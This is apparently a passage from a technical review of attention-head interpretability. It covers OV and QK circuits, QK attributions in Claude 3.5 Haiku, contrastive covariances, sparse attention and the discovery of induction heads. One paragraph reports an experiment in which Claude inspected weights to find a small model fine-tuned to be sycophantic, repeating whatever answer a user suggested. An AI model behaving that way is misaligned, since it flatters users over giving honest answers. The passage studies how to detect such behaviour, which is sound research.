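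Knowing the rule also helps researchers interpret ablations. When McDougall and colleagues removed the name-mover heads that predict the correct name, L10H7 had less to suppress. Its negative contribution therefore shrank, which hid part of the damage. L10H7 and a second negative head, L11H10, accounted for 39% of this compensation. A researcher who didn't know the rule could easily underestimate how much the name-mover heads matter.

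### Inferring functions from parameters alone

McDougall and colleagues set out to explain a particular head, while Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, applied the expanded OV matrix to every head in six models, the largest being Llama-3.1 70B. They collected token pairs for 20 relations, such as "France" and "Paris" for country to capital. A head's score for a relation is the share of pairs in which the second token is among the $k$ outputs that the first token raises most, with $k$ usually 10 or 25. They counted a head as implementing the relation if its score reached 15%, a threshold they chose partly by comparing against randomly initialised heads.

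They then checked the scores against what the heads write when Llama-3.1 8B runs on short prompts. For most relations the correlation was above 0.7, though it was only about 0.45 for matching a work to its location. This check reads the outputs through the same unembedding matrix, so both sides share the assumption that a head's output is best described in tokens. Ablation is a more independent test. In Pythia 12B, Elhelo and Geva removed up to 150 of the highest-scoring heads for a relation and measured accuracy on that relation and on control tasks:

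| Relation | Intact model | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed | Control tasks, before and after removing relation heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92, 0.63 |
| Word to first letter | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.91, 0.74 |
| Copying | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95, 0.88 |

The country-to-capital result is specific, but the heads for comparatives also serve other functions. The method also recovered the name-mover and negative name-mover heads in GPT-2 small. It found more heads with similar operations that circuit studies had not reported, 25 in GPT-2 small and 46 in GPT-2 medium. Elhelo and Geva suggest that these heads may serve related tasks, in which case a patching study of the original task could have been right to leave them out.

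Testing heads against a preset list of relations can reveal only the relations on that list, so Elhelo and Geva also looked for patterns without one. They took the tokens that each head's weights amplify most, listed the outputs those tokens raise, and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. Across 2,224 heads in two models, GPT-4o described a pattern for 62%, including one head that maps "day" to "month" and "month" to "year". People who checked a sample agreed with GPT-4o in 80% of cases about whether a pattern was present.

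Later work often studies the inside of a head with singular value decomposition, which expresses a matrix as a sum of simple pieces that each read one direction and write another. *Beyond Components* (2025) found separate functions within head 9.6 of GPT-2 small, a name-mover head, including marking salient entities and handling the start of a sequence. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) applies the decomposition to OV matrices and lists L10H7 and L11H10 among the heads that support factual answers. Copy suppression could also explain their role if the competing answer is a token copied from the prompt.

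The approach also works outside language models. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) decomposes the OV matrices of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and finds that many heads have the same functions that an earlier method inferred from activations. The earlier method could mislabel a head if its image dataset lacked the relevant concept, which cannot happen when the directions come from the weights. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* uses both weights and activations for every head in Llama 3.2-1B. It takes directions from the weights and describes them based on the texts that activate them.

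Language models can now do some of this analysis. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of three small character-level transformers, without their embedding or unembedding matrices, and did not let it run them. In all 15 runs, Claude multiplied out QK and OV products unprompted, and its answer included the induction head that Kundu had measured by running the model. It also named some weaker heads. When asked which language each model had learned, it answered "English" every time, although one had trained on Python and another on romanised Japanese.

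In a second experiment, Kundu fine-tuned three pairs of Gemma 3 270M models, training one model in each pair to repeat whatever answer the user suggested. This time Claude had the shared embedding matrix, and it compared how strongly each head's OV circuit copied answer labels such as "A" or "3". It picked the sycophantic model in all six runs. But there were only three pairs, and the honest models were close to chance on multiple-choice questions, so the contrast was mostly between copying and not copying. The heads Claude named also failed Kundu's attention test, though that test can't confirm a claim about copying. Kundu did not ablate those heads.

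### Where tokens stop being a good description

All these readings are easiest to trust for heads near the end of a model. L10H7, in the second-to-last layer, acts mostly on the logits directly. Heads in early layers write vectors for later heads and MLP layers to use, and those vectors need not resemble any token. In Elhelo and Geva's study, GPT-4o found patterns in 60% to 96% of the heads in the middle and upper layers, but in 20% to 60% of those in the early and last layers. Friedman and colleagues' rules, which use features as well as weights, fitted higher layers worse, because rules there have to describe inputs that earlier layers have already combined.

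The expanded matrix can miss the effects of MLP layers on both a head's input and its output. MLP layers change the vector at a position before a later head reads it, so the bare embedding may be a poor substitute. McDougall and colleagues' use of the first MLP layer corrects only for the earliest change. Elhelo and Geva tested the substitution on words that span several tokens, whose meaning earlier layers have to assemble. In 53 of 64 combinations of model and relation, the correlation stayed within 0.05 of the single-token result or improved, which supports the substitution for the relations they chose. An MLP layer after the head can also transform its output in ways the matrix doesn't capture.

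Layer normalisation is a smaller problem. It divides the residual stream by a factor that depends on everything in it, so the same entry can change the logits more on one prompt than on another. The factor is the same for every output token, so it doesn't change which tokens a head raises most. Rank-based measures, like those of McDougall and colleagues and of Elhelo and Geva, are therefore safer than the sizes of individual entries. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) ranks tokens differently, by how much of their unembedding vector lies in the directions a head can use.

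Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, is more pessimistic, calling the OV side the opaque half of attention. He used the logit lens to examine how a conventional model with 125 million parameters completed "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". Two MLP units had clear meanings, one for superlatives and one for negative words, but the attention heads promoted incoherent tokens, with "worst" ranked below 44,000th. He proposes changing the architecture so that each number in a value vector lies between 0 and 1 and can act as a detector for some property. In five such designs, 44% to 62% of these numbers became selective detectors with little loss of performance, though he trained each model only once.

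One prompt in a small model doesn't refute the regularities that Elhelo and Geva found across thousands of token pairs, and their method leaves many heads unexplained. Oskin's contrast with the QK side is less convincing. He considers that side readable because anyone can plot an attention pattern, but the plot doesn't explain why the head attends where it does.

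## Why a head attends where it does (the QK circuit)

An attention score is a single number, so researchers can't tell from a score of 5 between two positions whether the head matched a name, a topic or a distance. But the score is the dot product of two vectors, so if researchers can break both vectors into features, they can also break the score into parts.

### A score as a sum over pairs of features

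The score $s_{ij}$ is bilinear in the two residual stream vectors, which means that if one vector stays fixed, the score is a linear function of the other. Suppose a sparse autoencoder approximates each vector as a sum of active features plus a constant bias $c$, and an error term $\epsilon$ holds whatever the features miss:

$$x_i = \sum_a f_a(x_i)\, d_a + c + \epsilon_i$$

Here $d_a$ is the direction of feature $a$, and $f_a(x_i)$ is how active the feature is at position $i$. Substituting this sum for both vectors and multiplying out gives

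$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \sum_a \sum_b f_a(x_i)\, f_b(x_j)\; d_a^\top W_{QK}\, d_b \;+\; \text{terms with a bias or an error}$$

Each term in the double sum pairs one feature at the query position with one at the key position. Its size depends on how active both features are in this text and on the number $d_a^\top W_{QK}\, d_b$, which depends only on the weights and the feature directions. The terms add up to the score. Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK attributions and list them by size. Ge, Zhu and colleagues had already broken scores down by feature in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), and Kamath and colleagues took the idea further.

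One of their examples is a short text that mentions visits to "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after the words "Aunt Mary". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues it with "Sue". The relevant heads attend from the last "Mary" back to "Sue", and two separate matches raise the score. With invented numbers, the table of terms might look like this:

| Feature at the query | Key feature: token after "Mary" | Key feature: name of an aunt or uncle |
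|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3 | 0 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | 0 | 2 |

"Sue" has both key features, so its score is 5. If the text also mentioned a teacher called Mary Jones, "Jones" would score 3, and the name of some other uncle would score 2. If these were the only three positions, the softmax would give "Sue" 84% of the weight, "Jones" 11% and the uncle's name 4%.

A head that compared a single number from the query with a single number from the key could not produce the zeros in the table. Every entry would be a row number times a column number, so the two entries that are zero would instead have to multiply to 3 × 2 = 6. "Mary" would attract the head to the names of all aunts and uncles, not just to tokens that follow "Mary". Keeping the two matches separate takes at least two dimensions (a table of rank 2). Kamath and colleagues saw no strong cross terms in the real attributions, but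 they call even this two-part picture a "dramatic oversimplification". For example, the query-side bias also interacted with general name features at the key, so these heads lean towards names whatever the query contains.

A researcher could find both matches by patching queries, but would have to think of a separate prompt for each. In the invented example, patching in a query from a text ending in "Aunt Jane" would remove the first match and lower the score for "Sue" from 5 to 2, which suggests that the head matches first names. Patching in a query from a text ending in "my friend Mary" would remove the second match and lower the score from 5 to 3.

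### What frozen attention patterns left out

Kamath and colleagues developed QK attributions to fill a gap in attribution graphs, which *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) had introduced a few months earlier. An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others, and which influenced the output, on one prompt. To build it, Ameisen and colleagues replaced the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to reproduce those layers' outputs using a few active features at a time.

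They wanted the input to each feature to be a sum of contributions from earlier features, so that each contribution would have a definite size that could serve as an edge weight. The softmax in attention and the division in layer normalisation prevent this. They therefore recorded the attention patterns and normalisation factors on the prompt and held them fixed, much as Elhage and colleagues had done in their thought experiment.

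Because the attention patterns are held fixed, an edge between two positions measures what the heads carried, but not why they attended there. On the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph has strong edges from "Sally" features at the first mention to the output "Sally". In effect, it shows only that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" was in the text. Earlier work on small models had explained such completions better, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their result might count as a step backwards.

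The gap was more serious for the multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, where the correct option was "(B) 1945". The graph connected features for tokens that follow "(b)" to the answer "B", but omitted the step in which the model picked 1945. Ameisen and colleagues manually found three "correct answer" features active on the right option, and interventions confirmed that they mattered. The rest of the mechanism was conjecture. They report many prompts on which the missing attention circuits made their graphs "essentially useless".

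The omission can also distort an otherwise informative graph. In the graph for a prompt that abbreviates the name of the fictional National Digital Analytics Group, the word "National" seemed to have almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected attention patterns, which the graph leaves out.

Circuit tracing is far from generic, since it follows features through every head's OV circuit. Even so, it could not explain why a head attends where it does, because nothing in the OV circuit determines that.

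### Finding the heads behind an edge

Explaining a head's scores is useful only if the head did something relevant to the prediction. The edges of the original graphs do not show whether it did, because each edge sums the effects of every head and every chain of heads between two features. The number of chains grows exponentially with the number of layers. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a path can go through one of the 12 heads or bypass them all at each layer, so there are $13^5 = 371{,}293$ possible paths through five attention layers, not counting the different positions a path can visit.

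Kamath and colleagues avoided the problem by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. An edge can then pass through several heads in parallel, but never through a chain of them. For a source feature with activation $a_s$ and direction $v_s$ at position $p_s$, and a target feature with activation $a_t$ and direction $v_t$ at position $p_t$, the part of the edge that attention carries is

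$$\sum_h a_s\, a_t\; A^h_{p_t p_s}\; v_t^\top W^h_{OV}\, v_s$$

Each term is one head's "head loading", which combines how much the head attended with how well its OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature. Suppose one head attends with weight 0.9 and has an OV factor of 0.2, while another attends with weight 0.3 and has an OV factor of 2. If both activations are 1, the loadings are 0.18 and 0.6, so the second head carried more of the edge despite attending less. Researchers can sort the heads by loading and then read the QK attributions of those at the top.

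Unlike transcoders, the residual-stream autoencoders in this design do not keep the path through the MLP layers linear. Kamath and colleagues warn that the resulting attributions may be uninterpretable or may hold only for the particular prompt. They also tried adding features for the outputs of attention layers and using learned replacements for those layers. Both approaches accumulated more error from layer to layer, and error terms came to dominate the attributions.

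### Aunt Sally and the multiple-choice question

On the Aunt Sally prompt, a few heads carried the edges from "Sally" to the final "Aunt". Their scores seemed to combine two heuristics, one favouring any name and another favouring the names of aunts and uncles.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues selected roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, choosing those with high loadings between the two tokens. They scaled down the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only in those heads' QK circuits, which left the information available for copying unchanged. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and instead predicted generic names for aunts. Patching the residual stream at "Sally" could not have separated the effect on where the heads attend from the effect on what they copy, because the same vector supplies both the key and the value. Patching only the keys could have separated these effects,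 but it would have replaced every feature in the keys at once.

The explanation also requires "Sally" to carry the information that it came after "Aunt". Another group of heads supplied this information by attending from "Sally" to the previous token. Their attributions mostly paired "first name" features at the query with features for titles that precede a name, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". These pairings can't be the full rule, because in a text with several titled names the same features would match every title. Position must also help the head choose the nearest one. Kamath and colleagues left the role of position for later work.

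They also looked at a French prompt for the opposite of "petit" (small), which the model completes with "grand" (large). Ameisen's group had suspected that some heads turn a meaning into its opposite, but could not explain what would trigger them. The head loadings did point to a limited set of heads, and their attributions involved "opposite" features at the query and "adjective" features at the key. Suppressing the "opposite" features made the model predict "petit" itself or near-synonyms such as "faible" (weak). Suppressing the "adjective" features had a similar but smaller effect.

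For the multiple-choice question, the attributions supported much of the earlier conjecture. The "correct answer" features at the key interacted with both the query-side bias and the query features for multiple-choice questions, so the heads tended to attend to correct answers in general, and more strongly in this context. Kamath and colleagues then suppressed the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B and injected them into option A or C, and report that the results validated the mechanism.

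The attributions explained how the model found the option it had marked as correct, but only part of how it identified 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" features received input from features for 1945 as the end of the war and from features for the end of the war in the question, but error terms hid the inputs from other tokens.

### Checking whether a banana is yellow

When asked for a yes or no answer to "The color of a banana is yellow?", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers yes, and it answers no if "yellow" is replaced with "red". Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence that it does.

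Tracing back from "Yes" led to a feature for plausible properties of things, while tracing back from "No" led to one for discordant statements. Both received strong input from the "banana" token, where the source features were mostly general ones about nouns, along with some about bananas. The source features differed somewhat between the prompts, but not in a way that explained the opposite outcomes.

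The edges were carried by what Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads in the yellow case and by a separate group, the discordance heads, in the red case. Pairing "yellow" at the query with "banana" at the key raised the concordance heads' attention scores and lowered those of the discordance heads, while pairing "red" with "banana" did the reverse. Each group then wrote a different output through its OV circuit. An attribution graph with frozen attention patterns would merge the two groups, so it would not explain why similar features had different effects.

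Kamath and colleagues tested the mechanism on the yellow prompt by suppressing a "yellow" feature and injecting a "red" one in these heads' queries. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of even one head was enough to flip an answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" through concordance heads took larger changes than turning "Yes" into "No" through discordance heads. They suggest that a statement may have to pass several checks to count as correct, whereas a single clear mismatch can rule it out.

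The same heads behaved similarly on "18+5=23?" and "18+6=23?". At "23", the query contained features for numbers spaced five apart, which interacted with the "5" or the "6" at the key. Again, there was no clear sign that the model had calculated the sum before comparing it. The weights alone also provide some support, since the eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ tend to be positive for concordance heads and negative for discordance heads. If $v$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, then $v^\top W_{QK} v = \lambda \lVert v \rVert^2$, so a positive eigenvalue raises the score when query and key share that direction, and a negative one lowers it.

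The banana prompts also show how patching can give a misleading null result. They differ only in the colour word, which comes after "banana". Since a token cannot attend to later positions, the vectors at "banana" are identical in both prompts, in every layer. Patching them from one prompt into the other would change nothing, even though the heads attend to that position. A corrupted prompt about strawberries would avoid the problem.

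Patching individual heads would work better here, because the concordance and discordance heads write different things at the colour word. Kamath and colleagues note that other researchers had already used a form of attribution patching to find consistency heads in open models. They also cite patching experiments on QK circuits for multiple-choice answers and for linking entities to their attributes. Patching can therefore find such heads and, with carefully designed prompts, test what they compare, though in this case the attributions suggested what the comparison was.

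### A head that attends to the odd one out

Luger and colleagues noticed that one head in the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly attends between places, people and teams. It favors less closely associated pairs, the opposite of what one would naturally guess. In one text, it attended from the basketball team "Knicks" to the player Jason Kidd, but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for. In sentences the researchers wrote themselves, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did.

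Luger and colleagues then generated 185 sentences that each list five cities and state that all are in one country, although one city is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other four. If the head's attention did not depend on the relation between city and country, this would happen about 20% of the time. They call the behaviour same-set suppression.

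To find its source in the QK circuit, they measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point opposite ways. They first subtracted the average country vector from each country's vector and the average city vector from each city's, so that the comparison depends on what distinguishes one country or city from another.

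| Comparison | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Country and its own cities, in the residual stream | +0.17 |
| Country's query and its own cities' keys | −0.47 |
| Country's query and the keys of cities elsewhere | +0.01 |

This head gives the foreign city the highest score, even though a country's vector in the residual stream resembles those of its own cities. The score depends on the vectors after the query and key matrices have transformed them. If $u$ is a direction that "Spain" and "Seville" share, its contribution to the score is proportional to $u^\top W_{QK}\, u$, which can have either sign. For this head, the shared information makes a negative contribution, which lowers the scores of a country's own cities. A probe could probably recover "Spain" from the vectors of both "Spain" and "Seville", but a researcher who saw this would reasonably guess that the head uses the shared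 information to find a country's cities.

Controlled sentences and the geometry of the QK circuit both support the rule, but it describes only part of what the head does. The head also attends strongly on some texts that have nothing to do with places, and on others that mention places from a single region, so none is the odd one out.

One puzzling case did fit after further analysis. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "a real laugh". The largest QK attribution paired an Ivory Coast feature at the query with a Zambian feature at the key. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they substituted the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27. The Zambian feature had reached "a" through an earlier head, which attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian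 charity, an example of composition through the key. The attention pattern alone doesn't show that "a" carried this feature.

### Testing for a feature chosen in advance

QK attributions require a trained dictionary of features. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* offers an alternative for researchers who already have a property in mind. For each query $q$, they collect keys $k^+$ that match it on the property and keys $k^-$ that don't, while keeping everything else as similar as possible. Then they compute

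$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\left[q\,(k^+)^\top\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[q\,(k^-)^\top\right]$$

The matrix $q k^\top$ contains the product of every query coordinate with every key coordinate. Averaging these matrices over each set of keys and subtracting one average from the other cancels what the two sets share, so $\Delta C$ contains only the interactions that depend on the property. The singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ gives the directions in query space and key space that encode the property, and the number of large singular values gives the property's rank.

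The researchers first tried the method on small heads trained to match items on two hidden variables. It recovered the correct rank of both variables as long as the head had enough dimensions to represent them separately. When they swapped the recovered parts for both variables between two keys at once, all the attention moved from one item to the other. In heads with too few dimensions, the variables occupied overlapping directions, and the method no longer found the correct ranks.

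They then applied it to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. One task used heads that attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits. Another used texts that place nine objects in labelled boxes and then ask which box holds the jam. A model can find that box by remembering that the jam came second, say, or by using the identity of the object. The results for Llama were:

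| Property | Rank | Effect of swapping that part of the keys |
|---|---|---|
| Category | 1 for each category | Moved much of the attention, but not all |
| Order of mention | Usually 2 or 3 | Moved some of the attention |
| Identity of the object | Usually 9 or 10 | Moved some of the attention |
| Order and identity together | | Moved most of the attention |

In the box task, swapping random parts of the same size had almost no effect. The attention that did not move suggests the heads also use properties the researchers had not tested.

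Researchers can also use the recovered directions to split an individual score into parts due to order, identity, and neither. They project the query onto the order directions, then project what is left onto the identity directions, and the remainder gives the unexplained part. If the two sets of directions overlap, the split depends on which set they project out first. In one example, some wrong boxes got part of their score from order or identity. Such errors may not show up in the attention weights, because a box with a moderately high score can still receive hardly any attention after the softmax.

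Like a probe, the method can find only properties that someone thought to test. But a large $\Delta C$ for order shows that a head's queries and keys align according to order, which a probe's accuracy can't show, and the swaps show that this alignment directs attention.

### From one prompt to general rules

QK attributions explain a head's behaviour on one text at a time, which keeps the number of terms manageable. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs. A rule for all texts has to cover every pair of features in the dictionary. Luger and colleagues used a dictionary of 10 million features, which gives $10^{14}$ pairs.

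To limit this growth when extracting rules from GPT-2 small, Friedman and colleagues kept 100 promising key features for each output feature and the 100 best query features for each key feature. They then ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs. Ranking by gradients on a small sample of text recovered more of the cases when the output feature was active than ranking by weights did, but it also produced more false positives.

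One of Friedman and colleagues' absence rules concerns a feature that seemed to activate at the end of web addresses, where "com" follows "://". If the text contained "twitter", that token drew attention away and lowered the feature's activation. In tests on first-layer features, they added such distractors to texts that normally activated a feature, and each extra copy lowered its average activation further.

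The search also found features that depend on how often a word appears, such as one that was more active when "games" occurred several times. Rules about a single pair of tokens miss this behaviour. The search relies on the assumption that the key features that attract attention are the ones that matter for the output, but a head's attention might depend on position while its output depends on meaning.

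### Changing or replacing the attention layers

Other researchers have tried to simplify the explanation by changing the model. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) added a gate to each pair of positions in each head. The gate multiplies the attention weight by 0 or 1, and further training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the model's loss near a target. Since all the gates for a query position can close, a head no longer needs somewhere to attend when nothing is relevant.

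After this training, GPT-2 used only 0.22% of its possible connections between positions, and the larger OLMo-7B used 0.44%. The target loss was 3.50 for GPT-2, up from 3.48 originally, and 2.29 for OLMo, up from 2.25. On a prompt that required copying a sequence of letters, Draye and colleagues ranked GPT-2's heads by patching and counted how many accounted for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. It took 9 heads in the sparse model and 61 in the original. Sparse attention therefore also makes generic patching easier to interpret.

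The gain was also large for attribution graphs. In the sparse GPT-2, accounting for 90% of an edge took on average 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the influence from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. Draye and colleagues say their analysis agrees with that of Kamath and colleagues, but the two only partly agree. The "opposite" features acted through the query in the French prompt but through the key in the sparse GPT-2, where the query depended mainly on features for bracketed tokens. The models and prompts differ, so neither result refutes the other.

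A sparse model's heads may have learned a simpler method during the extra training, so its circuits are good evidence about the sparse model but weaker evidence about the original.

OpenMOSS, a research team at Fudan University, leaves the original model unchanged and builds a complete replacement model, using transcoders for the MLP layers and learned units called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention) for the attention layers. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced public graphs based on such replacements for Qwen3-1.7B. Each attention unit is a node in the graph with its own explanation, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lists the query and key features that contributed most to its scores, individually and in pairs.

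It is less clear that the learned units attend for the same reasons as the original heads. Ameisen and colleagues warn that a replacement model can reproduce outputs through different mechanisms, and this one replaces attention as well. Luger and colleagues add that Lorsa simplifies what each unit writes, but its QK circuits still have many dimensions. The attention scores therefore remain hard to summarise.

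### What the sum does not explain

Even a complete list of terms explains a score, while the attention weight depends on all the scores in the row. For two key positions $j$ and $k$, the softmax gives

$$\frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ik}} = \exp\left(s_{ij} - s_{ik}\right)$$

Only the differences between scores affect where a head attends. Adding 10 to all three scores in the "Mary" example would leave the percentages unchanged. A term that pairs a query feature with the constant key-side bias is the same at every key position, apart from the effects of normalisation, so it could be the largest term on the list without affecting where the head attends.

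Explaining why the head attends to one position therefore requires comparing that position's terms with those of other positions. Kamath and colleagues can compute attributions, including negative ones, for every position, but they still have to look for important inhibitory effects by hand. Luger and colleagues studied one pair of positions at a time, which they note would miss a head that attends to one kind of token when it is present and to another kind when it isn't.

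Position adds a further complication. Many current models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on where they are in the text. The score becomes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top R_{j-i}\, W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

where the rotation $R_{j-i}$ depends on the distance between the two tokens. The expansion into pairs still works for any given distance, but the same pair of features can contribute a different amount when the tokens are further apart. No feature in the residual stream has to represent that distance, so the list may show that a pair's contribution is small without showing that distance is the reason.

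Features also leave part of each vector unexplained, and a larger part of the score, because the score multiplies the two sides together. If named features accounted for 90% of what each side contributes, pairs of named features would account for only about 81% of the score. For the earlier attribution graphs, Ameisen and colleagues measured the share of influence from input to output that passed only through features rather than error terms. With 10 million features, this share was 0.61 for a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for transcoders trained layer by layer. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a smaller gain of 0.04 from choosing more flexibly how many features each layer may use, and still describes the error terms as opaque.

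Finally, other heads may do the same job as the one a researcher has explained. Kamath and colleagues had to change as many as a tenth of the heads to stop the model from repeating "Sally". They suspect that when one head stops attending, another in a later layer takes over. When they held the attention patterns of all the other heads fixed, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads. An explanation of a head may therefore be correct even if changing that head's scores alone doesn't change the output.

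## Induction heads: how they were found and whether patching would have found them

An induction head can repeat a phrase only if a head in an earlier layer has prepared the tokens it searches through, so any explanation has to cover how the two heads combine. Researchers found induction heads by studying how heads combine, and they published enough detail to compare their approach with a generic one.

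### Three kinds of composition

A later head can use an earlier head's output to compute its queries, keys or values. Query composition changes which keys a position matches, key composition changes which queries a position matches, and value composition changes what information the later head passes on.

Elhage and colleagues distinguish value composition from query and key composition because it doesn't change the later head's attention pattern. Two heads linked through values act like one extra head, with the pattern $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ and the OV matrix $W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}$. For instance, if one head finds the subject of a clause and the other finds the previous clause, the pair could carry forward the subject of the previous clause. Query and key composition don't reduce to an extra head, because they change the scores that enter the softmax.

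To find out which heads compose, Elhage and colleagues multiply the weight matrices of an earlier head $h_1$ and a later head $h_2$. For key composition, the measure is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\, W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\rVert_F\;\lVert W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Query composition uses the transpose of $W_{QK}^{h_2}$ instead, and value composition uses $W_{OV}^{h_2}$. If the earlier head writes only in directions that the later head's keys ignore, the result is zero. Random matrices overlap a little by chance, so Elhage and colleagues subtract the average for random matrices of the same shape. The measure needs no text and covers every pair of heads at once. But a high value shows only that the later head can read the earlier one, and doesn't reveal what passes between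 them.

### From "Dursley" to "Durs", token by token

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a later paper, studies a two-layer model whose tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". If a text begins "Mr Dursley was" and has reached "Mrs Durs", the model should therefore predict "ley" next.

The work starts in the first layer, with a previous-token head. At every position, this head attends one token back and writes information about that token into the residual stream. Each position then holds its own token along with a trace of the one before:

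| Token at the position | Trace left by the previous-token head | Match with the query "urs" |
|---|---|---|
| D | Mr | No |
| urs | D | No |
| ley | urs | Yes |
| was | ley | No |

At the second "urs", the induction head in the second layer forms its query from the current token. Its keys depend on the traces, so the best match is the position of "ley", where the trace is "urs". The head attends there, and its OV circuit copies the token "ley" to the output. The key and the value come from the same position, but the key uses the trace and the value uses the token.

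The shift by one token is essential. If the keys depended on each position's own token, the second "urs" would match the first "urs", and a copying head would predict "urs" again.

In symbols, and ignoring all other first-layer heads, the residual stream at position $j$ is roughly $W_E t_j + W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} W_E t_{j-1}$ when the induction head reads it. The second term adds the following to the attention score:

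$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\; t_i^\top \left(W_E^\top\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E\right) t_{j-1}$$

The matrix in brackets has a row for every possible current token and a column for every possible token just before position $j$. For induction, its diagonal entries should be large, since they raise the score when the two tokens are the same. An ordinary one-layer model can't contain this term because $W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}$ and $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ belong to heads in different layers.

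Elhage and colleagues point out that models with position embeddings in the residual stream could use a kind of arithmetic on positions instead of key composition. Such a model could look up where "urs" occurred before and then attend to the next position.

### The route to the discovery in 2021

Elhage and colleagues studied a two-layer transformer with no MLP layers. In the composition figure they first published, one first-layer head fed into several second-layer heads, and only through their keys. The first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, and less to the current token and the token two positions back.

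The figure gave them a few heads to look at but didn't show what those heads did. To find out, they examined value-weighted attention patterns on the opening of the Harry Potter book. The second-layer heads often attended to an earlier copy of the token about to come next, which was especially clear in the pieces of "Dursley" and "Potters". If their hypothesis was right, the heads should do the same even on meaningless text. They tested this stronger prediction on the repeated random tokens and confirmed it.

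Elhage and colleagues then returned to the weights. If the heads work as described, the OV circuit should copy tokens and the bracketed matrix above should match tokens with themselves. They applied their eigenvalue score to both, and all the induction heads scored high on each. They also considered whether this test was circular, since they had picked the heads for their key composition. But the composition measure depends only on the size of the matrix entries, so a pair of heads that avoided matching tokens could score just as high on it, while its eigenvalues would be negative.

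In a separate experiment, the researchers tested whether they had been right to ignore value composition. They recorded the attention patterns, held them fixed, and ran the model repeatedly while limiting how many heads a path could pass through. Paths through two heads in a row had little effect on the loss, the model's average prediction error. Because the patterns were fixed, the experiment couldn't test the effects of query or key composition.

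Elhage and colleagues say they originally looked at these heads because their key composition was higher than chance, so we know that attention-specific analysis played a role in the discovery. The rest of the sequence is less certain, since a paper may not present findings in the order researchers made them. The paper's list of contributions credits Chris Olah with discovering induction heads but does not describe how he did it.

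### A software error that favoured induction

The composition figure turned out to be wrong. Elhage and colleagues had written a library to speed up calculations with products of large matrices, and it reordered the factors. For key composition, they meant to compute

$$\lVert W_Q^{h_2\top} W_K^{h_2} W_O^{h_1} W_V^{h_1}\rVert_F$$

but the library moved a factor from one end of the product to the other, for example giving

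$$\lVert W_K^{h_2} W_O^{h_1} W_V^{h_1} W_Q^{h_2\top}\rVert_F$$

Reordering of this kind is safe for eigenvalues and for the trace (the sum of the diagonal), but it can change the Frobenius norm. Two small matrices are enough to show the difference:

$$A=\begin{bmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{bmatrix},\quad B=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix},\quad AB=\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix},\quad BA=\begin{bmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{bmatrix}$$

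Both products have a trace of 0, but their norms are 0 and 1.

The mistaken product starts with the directions that the later head's query reads, sends them through the earlier head, and then applies the later head's key weights. It is large when the query and the shifted key depend on the same kind of information, as induction requires. The faulty measure therefore responded strongly to induction and filtered out other kinds of composition.

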